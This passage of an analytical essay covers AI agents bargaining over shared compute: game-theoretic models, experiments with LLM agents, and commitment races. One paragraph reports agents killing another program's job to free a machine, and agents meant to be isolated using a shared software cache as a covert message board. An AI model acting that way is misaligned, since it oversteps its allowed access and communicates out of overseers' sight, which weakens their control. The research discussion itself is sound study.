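With both factors at 0.9, the first agent does 47 percent of the work. If its own factor falls to 0.8, it does 64 percent, because the other agent can better afford to wait. (The paper's worked example gives 29 percent, which matches the formula only if the two factors are swapped.)

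The option to leave also affects the terms when nobody uses it. In another example, the wall has 20 sections. A round of delay is as bad for the paint agent as painting 2 extra sections, and as bad for the brush agent as painting 3. By the second round, the paint agent would leave rather than paint more than 13 sections, and the brush agent would leave rather than paint more than 11. If the brush agent makes the first offer, it proposes 10 each. The paint agent could refuse and then insist that the brush agent paint 11, leaving 9 for itself. But painting 9 after a delay is as bad as painting 11 now, so the paint agent accepts 10. If the paint agent makes the first offer, the same reasoning leads it to paint 11 sections and the brush agent to paint 9.

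### What experiments on shared resources have found

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the compute example. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, and they could run commands only on one shared machine. In the basic setting, each agent had 1,000 credits to bid with and 25 minutes per task. Each agent requested a queue position and a length of time, and made a bid. The agents could then negotiate in private messages before voting on a schedule. They bargained in order to get other work done, whereas in earlier studies, such as a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, the interaction itself was the agents' task.

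The researchers told the agents to rely mainly on bids, but the newer large models also made deals that lasted more than one round. When they had memory, agents running GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27 percent of rounds and traded favours in 18 percent, but they did neither without it. Opus 5 agents showed concern for their reputation in 30 percent of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Haiku 4.5 showed none of this behaviour.

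Agents could privately reject a deal, but the machine would not sit idle because the scheduler had a default allocation. None of the study's 21 categories of behaviour is a threat to refuse. The closest is exclusion, in which allied agents favour each other over an outsider with a similar claim. It occurred in at most 6 percent of rounds for any model. A language model first suggested more than 30 categories, and the researchers removed those that were redundant or lacked enough evidence, so they may have dropped rare threats. They leave to future work whether agents learn to punish defectors.

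Deadlines did affect bidding in the study. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid 101 credits on average, compared with 46 for agents with more time. In the third task, agents close to their deadline bid 70 and the others bid 225. Kumar and colleagues think the agents had learned to recognise when they had too little time left to finish, and so stopped competing. Some alliances also broke down into bidding wars late in a run. This might be an end effect like the one in human experiments, but the agents also wrote reports after each task, which encouraged them to discard strategies that had not worked.

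Other experiments give agents less opportunity to refuse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents either use one of two services with limited capacity or wait. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents request a resource at the same time, and each receives a share proportional to its request. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) starts from the problem of many assistants sharing an online service that limits how often they can use it.

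| Study | Could an agent refuse a split? | Could it remember partners? | Did threats appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes, in private talks, but the scheduler had a default | Yes, except in the no-memory tests | Not among the 21 categories |
| *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* | No | No, the shared record covered the services | No bargaining took place |
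| *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* | No, a formula set the split | Only through the results of past rounds | Agents could only change their requests |
| Du | No | No, the agents were anonymous | Agents could not communicate |

The two agents in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) had more freedom. They divided bandwidth and processor capacity between parts of a mobile network, drew their starting point from a shared memory, and could reject proposals and make counter-proposals. But the study is about how agents handle uncertainty and rare failures. None of these experiments tests whether refusing a split gets an agent more compute later.

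Results on costly punishment suggest that current agents might use such threats badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulates groups of four that contribute tokens to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. In the human experiment it copies, allowing punishment raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but among the language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. How much an agent had suffered in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next, and random punishment gives others no reason to behave better.

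Outside the laboratory, Kumar and colleagues mention reports of agents killing another program's job to free a machine, which is close to the threat in the Mars example. They also describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used a shared software cache as a message board. The agents invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files. A veto might have worked as a threat, but we can't tell from an account pieced together afterwards what an agent lost by using it or whether others yielded because of it.

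Researchers could use the compute example as a direct test by pairing the same two agents for an uncertain number of rounds, varying the guaranteed hours, and checking whether offers rise after refusals. Comparing guarantees of 20 and 45 hours would also show whether the agents respond to how much they stand to gain.

### Fixed rules and shared records

An operator can avoid bargaining by fixing the allocation rule, but agents may then compete in some other way. Under the proportional formula, an agent that requests 150 hours while another requests 50 gets three-quarters of the resource, so both have reason to exaggerate unless large requests are penalized. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) suggests a scheduler that limits the resources for trial runs and withdraws access to them from agents that misuse it. Because the scheduler carries out the punishment, no agent has to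 give up its own compute to punish another.

Fixed rules can also ignore useful information. Kraus describes a NASA system in which each data centre stored data on certain topics, even if most of the users were far away. In a model where the centres could negotiate, they reached better allocations. If any centre left the talks, a predefined allocation took effect. Any allocation that every centre preferred to this fallback could be an equilibrium, much as in the folk theorem, so the fallback did not determine the outcome. The proposed solution was for each centre to suggest an allocation and for all of them to adopt the one that scored highest on total benefit or another measure of the common good.

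Shared records of conduct could let agents avoid partners who break deals. But Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation was less effective than repeated play, and in Sarker and colleagues' study, accurate trust scores helped agents only after they were given advice. Shared records may also conflict with security. In the system where agents represent computing clusters, each agent handles only one job and cannot share information with the others, so it would not know that a user had broken an earlier deal.

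A shared record of past successes can lead agents to crowd the same resource, even when the record is accurate. In the experiment with two services, one could handle six jobs and the other two, and nine jobs remained. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna or Haiku saw the record, nearly all chose the larger service. This raised the number of completed jobs by up to 1.83 when few had chosen that service before, but sometimes lowered it slightly when many already had. If all nine agents choose the larger service, at least three fail while the smaller service's two places stay empty.

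### Commitments that bind only if everyone agrees

Agents may also agree on a split and then ignore it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes an agent that announced a plan based on one resource and then submitted an allocation heavy in another. An enforceable commitment prevents this.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents make such commitments. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The environment carries out the plan if everyone commits; otherwise, each agent acts freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can then agree to cooperate without risking that the other will defect, and the researchers prove that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

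The learning method trains each agent to make proposals, decide when to commit, and act when there is no deal. It resembles opponent shaping because an agent adjusts its proposals partly to influence the other agents' willingness to commit. The method can use the others' actual decision rules or estimates of them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be acting independently.

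Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while ordinary independent learners ended up defecting. In a contribution game with up to ten agents, those trained with the penalty accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals.

A repeated game of conflict more closely resembles two agents sharing one machine. In each round, an agent can yield or insist. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. No outcome of a single round benefits both, but taking turns insisting gives each an average of 0.5 per round. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns.

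The simulated environment enforced every agreement, so a real system would need a scheduler that could do the same. These games also have fairly obvious fair solutions, which makes them a weak test of how agents would choose among unequal splits. Each agent has a veto because all must agree. In the compute example, a plan for A to use 70 hours and B to use 30 takes effect only if B commits, and otherwise each gets 20. This is still an ultimatum game, and enforcing agreements does not determine which split the agents will accept.

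### Racing to commit first

An agent that can commit without the other's agreement has a reason to do so first. If B commits irrevocably to taking 70 hours and A learns of this in time, A can only choose between 30 hours and the fallback of 20. A could do the same to B. If both commit to 70 before hearing from each other, their demands add up to 140 hours, and each gets the fallback of 20.

Suppose neither agent can see whether the other has committed, and that without any commitments they would split the time evenly. In the equilibrium where both choose at random whether to commit, each commits two-thirds of the time, so both commit and clash 44 percent of the time. Each gets about 37 hours on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

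*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the division of compute as one example of what future AI systems might bargain over. In this model, agents can make commitments before bargaining starts, and can first choose what to learn about each other. An agent might avoid learning about the other's commitments so that the other has nothing to gain by committing early. This is risky because the other agent can do the same.

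DiGiovanni points out that agents can also make conditional commitments, which give them an alternative to making a rigid demand or giving in to whoever commits first. In the compute example, A could commit to accepting 50 hours if B also accepts 50, and to taking the fallback if B demands more. If B learned of this before making its own commitment, it would gain nothing by demanding 70. The two could still clash if they had different ideas of a fair split, for example because B had the more urgent job. DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation and assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and no experimental results support it.

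Requiring every agent to agree to a joint plan would not end the race to commit first, since an agent could still commit in advance to rejecting any plan that gave it less than 70 hours. Guaranteeing each agent 45 hours would not end the race either, but it would reduce the hours wasted in a clash from 60 to 10.
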